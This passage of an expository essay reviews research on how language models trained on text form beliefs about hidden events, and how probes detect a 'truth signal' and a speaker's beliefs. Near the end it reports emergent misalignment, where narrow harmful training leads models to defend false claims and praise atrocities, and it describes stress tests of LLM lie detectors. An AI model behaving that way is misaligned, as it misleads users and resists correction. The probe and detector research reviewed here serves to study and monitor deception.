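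If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely, and two make it 94% likely. In one alphabet, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects, to test whether they would combine the evidence anyway, by analogy with the other alphabets. The networks mostly did, inferring the right amount from one effect but remaining somewhat underconfident after two that agreed.

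The researchers also found how the networks did this. After attention, one direction in the activations encoded whether the evidence favored plus, favored minus or was balanced, but not how much evidence there was. The network's final step, which rescales the activations, made the belief stronger when there were two effects than when there was one. When the researchers pushed the activations along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect moved together, as Bayes's rule requires. This shows that the networks used the belief about the cause for more than one prediction, which a probe alone couldn't show.

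The cause in this experiment was a symbol in the text, hidden only until it appeared. A similar corpus about the bridge would include a daily document that was always right about the closure. Training on that corpus would directly reward predicting the state of the bridge, unlike training on ordinary text. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest that future experiments use causes that never appear in the text.

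They also say that nobody could recover the cause's precise causal role from their data. The same groups of symbols would be equally common if one "effect" came first and produced the "cause", which then produced the other effect. In the bridge example, a report in the Courier would have led the council to close the bridge, and the Herald would then have reported the closure. Correlations alone can't distinguish this from a closure that both papers reported independently.

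### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Even if a network represents both the closure and the wire story, it might mix them in a single representation. To track every combination of several hidden parts, a network needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If it tracks each part separately, the number grows only linearly. Separate tracking loses no information if the parts are independent given the text so far, but otherwise it loses information about how they are related.

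In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running at once. Each token encoded the outputs of all five as one of 432 possible combinations, with nothing to mark the parts. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, compared with 10 for tracking the processes separately. During training, the network's activations shrank to about 10 effective dimensions, and linear maps recovered the belief states of each process, which shows that the network had learned the five-part structure from the text alone.

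In other runs, Shai and colleagues added dependencies that made separate tracking inaccurate. The networks still learned separate representations first and only gradually added dimensions to capture the dependencies. If language models have the same tendency, separate variables in a network are weaker evidence about the structure of its corpus, because the network may have separated things that depend on each other. The closure and the wire story are dependent in this way. A predictor that kept an independent probability for each would assign a 25% probability to the Courier printing "closed" and an invoice turning up on the same day, when the two occur together on 30% of days.

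Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, study parts that influence each other, as a council and a newspaper might. They prove that any pair of sequences, however produced, could have come from two agents responding to each other's outputs. This supports the skeptic, because we can then always describe a record as an exchange between a "world" and a "writer". The description is informative only if the two agents are simple.

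The agents in their experiments were simple, and linear maps recovered both agents' belief states from the transformers' activations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those expected under the new belief, though some other processes were harder to steer. The researchers then trained networks on groups of up to five agents passing messages around a circle. With three or more agents, the activations needed almost exactly as many dimensions as tracking each agent separately requires. Tracking every combination would have taken between 2.5 and 11 times as many.

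These networks received every agent's outputs. Ehrlich and colleagues also tested sequences that leave out one agent's outputs. This case is more relevant here because a bridge, for example, produces none of the text written about it. In their example, an ideal predictor needs 8 dimensions when it has both agents' outputs and about 22 when one agent's are missing, because it can no longer represent its beliefs about the two agents separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions when outputs were missing. Their average rose from 16 to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

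This result makes it less likely that a network would have a separate variable for an event that people know about only through one reporter. Suppose that in bad weather the agency is less accurate and the bridge closes more often. After the agency reports a closure, the probability that the bridge closed depends on how accurate the agency was that day, so the predictor has to track the closure and the agency's accuracy together. Invoices and timetables would help to separate them. Even then, there may be more than one way to divide the same process into parts, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer would favor.

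### What assumptions about writers can add

Independence is one assumption that makes hidden structure recoverable, and assumptions about what writers are trying to do are another. The 2022 theorem on reading entailment from an ideal language model assumed, in its simplest form, that writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. In the same paper, Merrill and colleagues also prove a version for more realistic writers, who try to be informative and brief. Such writers rarely add a sentence that follows from what they have just written. Someone who writes "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I have a cat". For these writers, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

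$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping there, and the right side compares repeating $y$ with stopping. The two are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself.

Another result in the paper assumes much less about writers. It shows that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that whenever two interpretations differ, at least one text is more probable under one than under the other. This condition is the same as identifiability, and the three newspapers that copied a wire story did not meet it for the closure. The theorem also does not provide a method for finding the relation.

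The amount of text needed is another obstacle. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences just by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For ten-word sentences, the estimate is ten million times higher. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make those estimates accurate for pairs that people almost never write, and the test depends on those pairs.

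Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on 12 language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the equation's left side minus the logarithm of its right side. On standard collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and better language models generally did better. But entailed sentences had higher scores on these collections, when in theory they should have had lower ones. The predicted direction worked better for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

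The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did, depending on the source, but writers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about 0.001%. Many of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up an argument. The researchers first tried a model of writers who repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, but it didn't explain the reversal. A model in which an explanation makes its conclusion easier to state might explain it, though they call this account incomplete. They also say that errors in the language models' probabilities could be responsible instead of writers' habits.

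The test therefore recovered information about meaning even though it relied on a wrong theory of how people write, but its scores were the reverse of what the theory predicted. The researchers could tell this because people had already labelled the sentence pairs. With only the corpus and the theory, they would have taken high scores as a sign that one sentence did not follow from the other.

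## Why training on text produces a signal for truth, and what that signal tracks

Researchers can often train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, even though nothing in the pretraining text labels a statement as true. If prediction alone produces this signal, something close to truth must help with prediction. A likely reason is that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. If a document has just claimed that the Moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too, so a predictor that detects the first falsehood can better predict what follows.

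### Groups of truthful writers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) builds on Andreas's idea that a model infers what kind of author wrote a text. The paper suggests that a model also groups authors into personas. For example, it might group the BBC with the New York Times because they share many beliefs and a formal style. No writer is an authority on everything, so a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting writers who are reliable on different subjects, which it can do only if their texts have something in common.

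To test this, Joshi and colleagues invented a corpus of arithmetic. Each line named a writer and gave an equation with an unfamiliar operator. Every operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to call true. If they chose addition, a truthful writer would give 5 for 3 and 2, and an untruthful writer would give 1.

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on two versions of the corpus. In one, two writers used the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each of the four writers was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no group of generally truthful writers. They then trained probes to predict, just before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. The probes were tested on operators left out of the probes'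 training. They did better, and their results varied less, when the corpus contained a truthful group.

The truthful group also affected the models' predictions about new writers. Joshi and colleagues added writers whose equations covered only three of the four operators. If the corpus had a truthful group, the model predicted that a writer who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful new writer would get the fourth wrong, because the most similar writer in the corpus had got it wrong.

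Whichever kind of writer the line named, further probes recovered the true answer from the activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then select one depending on the writer. A model trained on news could similarly represent both "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" as the day a bridge closed, and output one or the other depending on who is writing.

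This supports the idea that a predictor can separate a claim from the person making it. But the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, so nothing in the four-writer corpus identifies one pair of writers as truthful, just as nothing did in Andreas's encyclopedia. The network learned that the writers formed two pairs whose members agreed with each other. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features real models use to group truthful writers, and that those features might be spurious.

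They also found some evidence of such a grouping in a real model, Alpaca. Training it to answer some questions truthfully raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Many of those questions rest on a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of common misconceptions, the rate rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

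### Statements that are false together

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a network can learn a truth signal without clues from names or differences in style. It is enough that true statements occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

They look for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators labeled each mentioned event as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened ("certain-false"). About 2.09% of the mentions labeled as certain either way were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

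This is weak evidence that false statements cluster. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, instructed annotators to judge each event from the text alone, so "certain-false" means that the text presents the event as not having happened. In "The council did not close the bridge", the closure is certain-false, but the sentence may well be true. An accurate article about a cancelled project would contain many such mentions. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who collected them for *MAVEN*, say they come from Wikipedia. The hypothesis is still plausible, since conspiracy websites make many false claims and encyclopedias make few, but these figures don't measure that difference.

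The rest of Ravfogel and colleagues' work explores what would follow if the hypothesis were true. They invented a corpus in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. A true text might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A false text has random attributes in both places. Because each text is generated as true or false as a whole, whether the first attribute is correct helps predict whether the second will be.

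Suppose that 80% of the texts are true and that there are 512 possible attributes. A model that ignores the first statement should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% and spread the rest evenly over all 512. Its average loss on that token is 2.52 bits. A model that checks the first statement can do better. If the statement is true, the second attribute is certain and the loss is zero. If it is false, all 512 attributes are equally likely and the loss is 9 bits. Since 20% of the texts are false, the average loss is 1.80 bits, which is 0.72 bits lower than without the check.

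With a large number of attributes, the saving approaches the binary entropy of $\rho$, the share of true texts:

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Knowing whether a text is true provides 1 bit of information when half of the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. A model trained on almost entirely accurate text would therefore gain little from a truth signal, and a model trained only on accurate text would gain nothing.

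In this corpus, Ravfogel and colleagues treat a subject's frequent attribute in the training data as the true one. "Paris" follows "capital of France" in about 80% of the texts that contain the phrase, and each alternative follows it in about 0.04%. The network has no other access to the facts. If the generator had started from a list that gave Rome as the capital of France, the network would have learned the same kind of signal, with "Rome" as the true answer. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the truth signals that others have found in large models as consistency with the majority of the training examples.

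### How a single layer can check a statement

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a transformer with a single layer can compute the signal. The network first memorizes which attribute usually goes with each subject. When it reads a subject, it adds a component for the expected attribute and subtracts one for the subject. When it reads an attribute, it does the opposite, subtracting a component for that attribute and adding one for the subject that usually goes with it. In the simplest case, where the network adds and subtracts with equal strength, a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$ together contribute

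$$c(x,y)=\alpha\,\big(e_{s(y)}-e_x\big)+\beta\,\big(u_{a(x)}-u_y\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the usual attribute of $x$, and $s(y)$ is the usual subject of $y$. The vectors $e$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions in the activations, with $e$ standing for tokens the network has read and $u$ for tokens it might predict. The network learns the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

If the text contains the usual attribute, the two terms in each bracket are the same, so they cancel and the result has length zero. If the text is "capital of France, Rome", nothing cancels, and the four terms give a squared length of 4 when $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

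The network then rescales its activation vector to a fixed length. After a true statement, little remains of the first subject and attribute, so the expected attribute of the second subject takes up more of that length and the network predicts it confidently. After a false statement, the leftover components take up more of the length, and the prediction is less certain. In the toy model, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones only after the rescaling.

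The network therefore checks a statement by comparing it with what it has memorized. Accordingly, when Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of such a network on a corpus in which 99% of the texts were true, it memorized the facts first, in fewer than 1,000 batches. At that point, it still predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident after false statements. The signal took longer to appear with more accurate corpora, and it didn't appear at all when every text was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences, with 1% of the pairs false, also memorized the facts before they developed a truth signal.

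The evidence from large models supports the general idea better than the details. In Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a factual sentence was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct answer more probable again, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses the signal, as the hypothesis predicts. But a model that becomes less confident after two false sentences has learned something about the text, and perhaps about its author, without necessarily checking the next fact in any new way.

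Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training. Memorization rose quickly and then leveled off, while the gap in confidence between true and false contexts kept growing. But the truth signal started to appear before memorization was complete, and they found no evidence that rescaling produced it. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth signal and expect large models to use others.

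### Random errors and consistent errors

In the toy corpus, the correct attribute has two advantages. It is much more frequent than any alternative, and the errors are random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) separates these by making right and wrong answers equally frequent. Its main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors are random, and in another they follow a consistent false rule for each type of problem. For example, the rule for expanding brackets might multiply only the first term, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15.

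Krestnikov shows that a test is biased toward the right answer if it only checks whether the model gives that answer more probability than the wrong one in the corpus. Suppose a wrong answer could take ten forms, and a model gives half of its probability to the right answer and splits the other half evenly among the ten wrong ones. The right answer then has 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer wins every comparison even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. Krestnikov therefore calculates the right answer's share of the combined probability of the right answer and every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. A model that only matches the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%.

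A model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer a 59.0% share against random errors. The right answer won 87.4% of those comparisons on the biased test, which would have suggested a much stronger preference. The right answer's share was 48.8% against a consistent false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable regardless of truth, but the share was still only 49.3% among solutions of equal length. So the model modestly preferred correct answers to random errors, but did not prefer them to a consistent false system. Smaller models showed no preference in either case on this corpus, though on a second corpus the preference over random errors appeared at 12 million parameters.

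Frequency also matters, but its effect depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. Random errors are scattered across different answers, so the correct answer can remain the most probable even when they outnumber it. When the corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still had a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it. Each repetition of a consistent error supports the same false answer. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, a very small model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases, and at 80% it did so in 90% of cases.

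Krestnikov then tested whether the important property is that the model can predict the error. In this experiment each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the versions of the corpus differed mainly in how they chose which one to print. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn to anticipate the error. Other versions used the last digits of two or three numbers, which are harder to learn. Models with 474 million parameters gave these results on new problems, where 50% again means no preference:

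| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |

The share fell below 50% when the model could learn which error to expect, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the specific wrong answer that would have appeared in the corpus, and the rest of the probability went to other wrong answers, so the lower share doesn't mean that the models preferred the false system. Krestnikov points out that they may have been less sure of the correct answer.

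The first version of Krestnikov's paper offered a more ambitious explanation, that models might prefer truth because it compresses better. A predictor can be seen as a way of compressing text, and a short rule that generates all the correct answers takes less space to store than a long list of random mistakes. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this as a measured mechanism, though compression remains a motivation for the work. In one of the original experiments, going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely changed (47.9% to 47.8%). The win rate rose because the false answers' probability was split between two forms. In another experiment, false rules that took more space to store didn't increase the right answer's share either.

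One result complicates the contrast between random and consistent errors. A simple false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and left every later step correct, lost to the right answer, which had a 55.6% share. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but it means we can't conclude that a model will accept any falsehood as long as it is consistent.

### When the regular part of the record matches the facts

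These accounts explain why a predictor might represent whether a statement agrees with the claims that recur in many documents or follow a rule. This is not enough to show that predictors model events, because the same training on a corpus of well-organized falsehoods would produce the same kind of signal. But the signal captures more than which words tend to follow which, and in many cases it will agree with the facts.

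The most common answer in the text matches the facts most reliably when writers' errors are independent and scattered. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on an expert who often answers at random can outperform that expert if we make it choose its most probable answers. Suppose many people write about the day a bridge closed. Each has a 20% chance of knowing it was Tuesday and otherwise picks one of the seven days at random. About 31% of the documents will say "Tuesday" and about 11% will name each of the other days, so the most common answer is right even though most of the documents are wrong. A perfect predictor of these documents would give "Tuesday" a probability of only 31%, so we benefit from the agreement among writers only if we choose its most probable answer.

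*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this works with many experts as long as their errors are uncorrelated. If half of the writers instead copy a wire story that says "Wednesday", about 56% of the documents will say "Wednesday" and only 16% "Tuesday", so the most common answer will be false.

A model could partly avoid this problem by learning which sources to trust. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on conflicting biographies of invented people. It favored the newspaper-style version over the novel-style version in about 64% of comparisons. To find the source of such preferences, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional biographies mostly agreed with one of the groups. The model then tended to favor that group's version for other people too, even though each group had supplied one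 biography of each person. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

A claim from a trusted source could therefore outweigh a more common claim, which helps if newspapers that are right about well-documented events are also right about obscure ones. But in this experiment, a source earned trust by agreeing with other documents. If every other paper copied an inaccurate wire story, the one paper that sent a reporter to the bridge would look unreliable.

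Even where the record is accurate, a model may pick up the wrong regularity in it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo3 models at many points during pretraining. The models first saw claims that were obviously true or false, then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As training went on, they repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, without steadily improving. Both patterns exist in the record, since astronomy books state the fact about Mercury. So the experiment separates careful knowledge of the record from a rough impression of it, but it can't show whether a model has gone beyond the record.

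Most local news has no established claim to agree with. The toy network had memorized the capital of France, but a predictor reading the first report that a particular bridge has closed has no memorized answer to compare with the report. It can estimate how plausible the closure is and how reliable the writer seems. A signal based on either estimate would be useful, but it would be the same for a true report and an equally plausible mistake by the same writer.

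Documents can also be evidence against a claim without contradicting it directly. Suppose a thousand websites repeat that the bridge stayed open, but the contractor's invoices, the bus timetables and the drivers' posts all fit a closure. The websites' claim is the most frequent one, but it conflicts with how closures, repairs and diversions go together in the rest of the corpus. The toy corpus has no such connections, because each subject has only one attribute and nothing follows from it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that real text is full of logical connections between facts. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a large model's truth signal would track the websites' claim or the indirect evidence against it.

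## Whether the truth signal follows the facts or the speaker

A truth signal could also follow the speaker's beliefs rather than the facts, and either kind of signal would help with prediction. Suppose a prompt introduces a council spokesperson who wrongly believes that a bridge is open, and then gives the sentence "The bridge is open". A signal that follows the facts, as far as the network can infer them, should mark the sentence as false, while one that follows the spokesperson's beliefs should mark it as true.

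Asking a language model what it believes doesn't settle the matter. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it will probably answer in whatever way fits its training, and that anything in the prompt can influence the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for truth in the model's activations, but have repeatedly found that their probes were detecting something else.

### Searching for truth without labels

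Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that needs no examples labeled "true" or "false". It turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and trains a probe to give each a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to one, and they shouldn't both be 50%. The loss has a term for each requirement:

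$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(1-p_i^{+}-p_i^{-}\big)^2+\min\big(p_i^{+},p_i^{-}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $p_i^{+}$ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version of question $i$, and $p_i^{-}$ is the probability it gives to the "No" version. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, their sum differs from 1 by 0.1, which adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the loss, and the smaller probability adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Giving 0.5 to both would be consistent, but the loss would be $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

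Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a special structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. But the loss is the same for a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood, because swapping a probe's two outputs, such as 0.99 and 0.01, leaves it unchanged. The reports of the three newspapers had the same ambiguity. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves a similar result for another method, which finds the main direction along which paired true and false statements differ. Relabeling the statements within each pair doesn't change the direction, so someone has to supply one more bit of information to identify the true end.

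Opinions also have the structure that Burns and colleagues looked for. If the spokesperson believes that the bridge is open, they disbelieve that it is closed, so a probe for the spokesperson's opinion would have a low loss too. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that even arbitrary features can pass the test. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question mentions a bridge, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and the loss is zero, although the probe has no information about the answers.

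A linear probe can use such a rule only if the activations contain it in a suitable form, so only some properties could be mistaken for truth. But Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that the method picked out whichever feature was most prominent, which could be the opinion of a character in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is whether the statement ends in "Yes" or "No". The next most prominent difference may not be truth.

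### Labels and negations

Labels remove the ambiguity between true and false. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marks and Tegmark used them in 2023 with simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements. One of their probes subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction also worked well on other datasets. Pushing the activations along it made the model more likely to call a false statement true, so the model seems to use this information.

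Levinstein and Herrmann found that two earlier kinds of probe failed on negated statements, even when the training data included negations. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both put two closely associated names together, so a probe that had learned only the association would get the second sentence wrong. Vicidomini measured the effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. A direction found from statements without "not" scored 0.981 on other such statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

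The network may still represent more than associations. When Vicidomini combined the directions for ordinary and negated statements, the combined direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer model. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements about city locations ranked negated statements almost perfectly in reverse. From the middle layers onward, the probes worked on both ordinary and negated statements. The network seems to represent a sentence's wording in the early layers and compute whether the sentence is correct later. A study of only one layer could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the layer.

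### When the prompt disagrees

A network can retain a correct answer while producing a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces the experiment and reports that linear probes trained only on prompts without Bob could recover the correct answer when Bob was present. But the models also give the correct answer when Bob is absent, so the probes might have detected what another speaker would say rather than what is true.

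Stories separate events from beliefs more clearly. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) on short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed. This is good evidence that a network can hold separate variables for an event and for someone's belief about it. However, the network learns about the event from a narrator whose account settles what is true in the story, and a news report has no such narrator.

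Schouten and colleagues tested what happens when a text contradicts something the model may already have learned. They asked school science questions, such as which month has the shortest days in New York, and put relevant premises before the answer, including that New York is in the northern hemisphere. The text labeled each premise correct or incorrect. Labeling a true premise incorrect would not affect a network that relied on its own knowledge of geography, but a network that relied on the text would stop using the premise as support.

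In Llama2-7B, the results were closer to what we would expect if the signal followed the text. The most accurate probe gave right answers an average probability of 0.92 after the text described the premises as correct, but only 0.60 after it described the same premises as incorrect. The average for all answers without premises was 0.50. A similar probe trained on examples without premises gave 0.78 and 0.59. In a larger model, the researchers also pushed the activations for correctly labeled premises towards the "false" end of the direction, which lowered the probability of the conclusions that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points. The signal for the premise therefore seems to affect the signal for the conclusion.

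Irrelevant text also moved the signal. When the probe was trained on examples without premises, replacing the premises with random characters often changed the scores about as much as the real premises did. Training on examples with premises reduced the effect to about half. Random characters are no evidence about daylight in New York, so such a signal can't be a pure measure of what the network represents as true.

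Some of the models in these experiments had only been pretrained. Of two versions of one model, the one trained further as an assistant depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Results from chat models may therefore overstate how much a model that has only been pretrained follows the speaker.

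### Darwin and the ether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false claims that a historical figure would probably have believed with false claims the figure would have rejected, which varies the speaker's beliefs while keeping the facts fixed. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have agreed that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves, but would have rejected many other false claims about the science and history of his time. If a model playing Darwin represents the ether claim as truer than the claims he would have rejected, the difference can't come from the facts, because both kinds of claim are false.

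The researchers used ten historical figures and five general characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with 120 claims of each kind for every persona. They used both prompts and training to make Llama 3.3 70B adopt the personas. Some prompts described the persona in detail, and others gave up to 32 biographical facts without naming the person. The training used 300 answers written in character, and afterward the model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time.

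They then applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. One measure, the lift, is how much role-play training raises the probe score of claims the persona would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. Training raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted in Darwin's time and still are. Although the model spoke as Darwin, its truth signal hardly moved towards his beliefs.

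The protection gap compares the change in score for the persona's own mistaken beliefs with the change for false claims the persona would have rejected. For role-play training, the gap was 0.93 in the probe's raw units, which differ from the units of the lift, and it was positive for all 15 personas. The gap can be large while the lift is tiny because role-play training lowered almost all scores. At one layer, it lowered the scores of claims the persona would have rejected by 1.67 and those of true claims by 1.00, but those of the persona's own mistaken beliefs by only 0.07.

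I would not put much weight on this gap. For Llama, it disappeared when the researchers retrained the probe on the role-playing model and used the false-to-true scale. At another layer, though, retrained probes gave nearly the same scores as the original. Much of the gap also had little to do with the particular persona. Thirty-two facts about a persona produced a gap of 0.88 at that layer, but facts about other personas produced 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about subjects like Antarctica produced 0.33. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biographies produced a positive gap.

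A further test gives better evidence that the network keeps the speaker's beliefs apart from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe to distinguish the two kinds of false claim, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model has information about what people of an era would have believed that isn't simply a weaker form of the truth signal. Some of the accuracy may come from subject matter, however, because the instructions for writing the claims specified superseded theories for one kind and included fabricated historical events for the other.

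Even without role-play, the truth probe gave the believed falsehoods slightly lower scores than the rejected ones. Many old books present the ether as real and other superseded theories as true, so the signal doesn't simply reflect whether anyone has ever seriously asserted a claim.

### Training that moves the signal

Other kinds of training did move the truth signal. Sturgeon and colleagues used Open Character Training, which trains a model on a persona's voice and worldview and then on in-character descriptions of itself. On Llama, this raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.12. It also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, while role-play training did not lower them.

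The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In tests with false claims about many subjects, those that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28 on Llama, while those on neutral subjects hardly changed.

The models' behavior changed in a similar way. The researchers had each model assert a false claim and then told the model that many experts disagreed.

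| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift towards "true" | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character already available in the model, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. The results fit this explanation, but the lifts were measured on different kinds of claims. "The ether transmits light" is a mistake about physics, while "Stalin was a great leader" is partly a moral judgment, so a probe trained on plain facts may respond to it for reasons other than truth, such as approval of the claim. The researchers also retrained the probe for each altered model because emergent misalignment had rotated the truth direction considerably, but the original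 probe gave equal or larger lifts.

A text predictor benefits from keeping speakers' beliefs separate from the facts because it has to switch between many speakers. Training on a single speaker removes much of that benefit.

### Flat-earthers under the same prompt

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the probes on claims that someone else had put into the conversation, so we don't know whether the model would have made those claims itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models generate the falsehoods themselves. They used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes around the Earth, and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered almost 1,500 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. For example, the assistant said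 that the 1969 Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said that the government had filmed it in a studio.

Most earlier probes seemed to work on these answers, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer followed an assistant prompt and every false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the statement that the Moon landing was real now followed an instruction to be a conspiracy theorist.

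Three of the earlier probes fell below chance. One of them, trained using a follow-up question about whether the model had just lied, dropped from a score of 0.901 to 0.328. At that score, it ranked the false answer as more truthful in about two-thirds of comparisons. Other probes, including one trained on plain factual statements in a chat format, hardly changed.

Persona prompts change more than the speaker's beliefs. They make the false answer more likely, and they make it the answer that follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these explanations:

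- To separate truth from likelihood, they used a quiz that rewarded wrong answers, until the model expected another wrong answer.
- To separate truth from the speaker's belief, they described a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and left the model free to agree or disagree with her.
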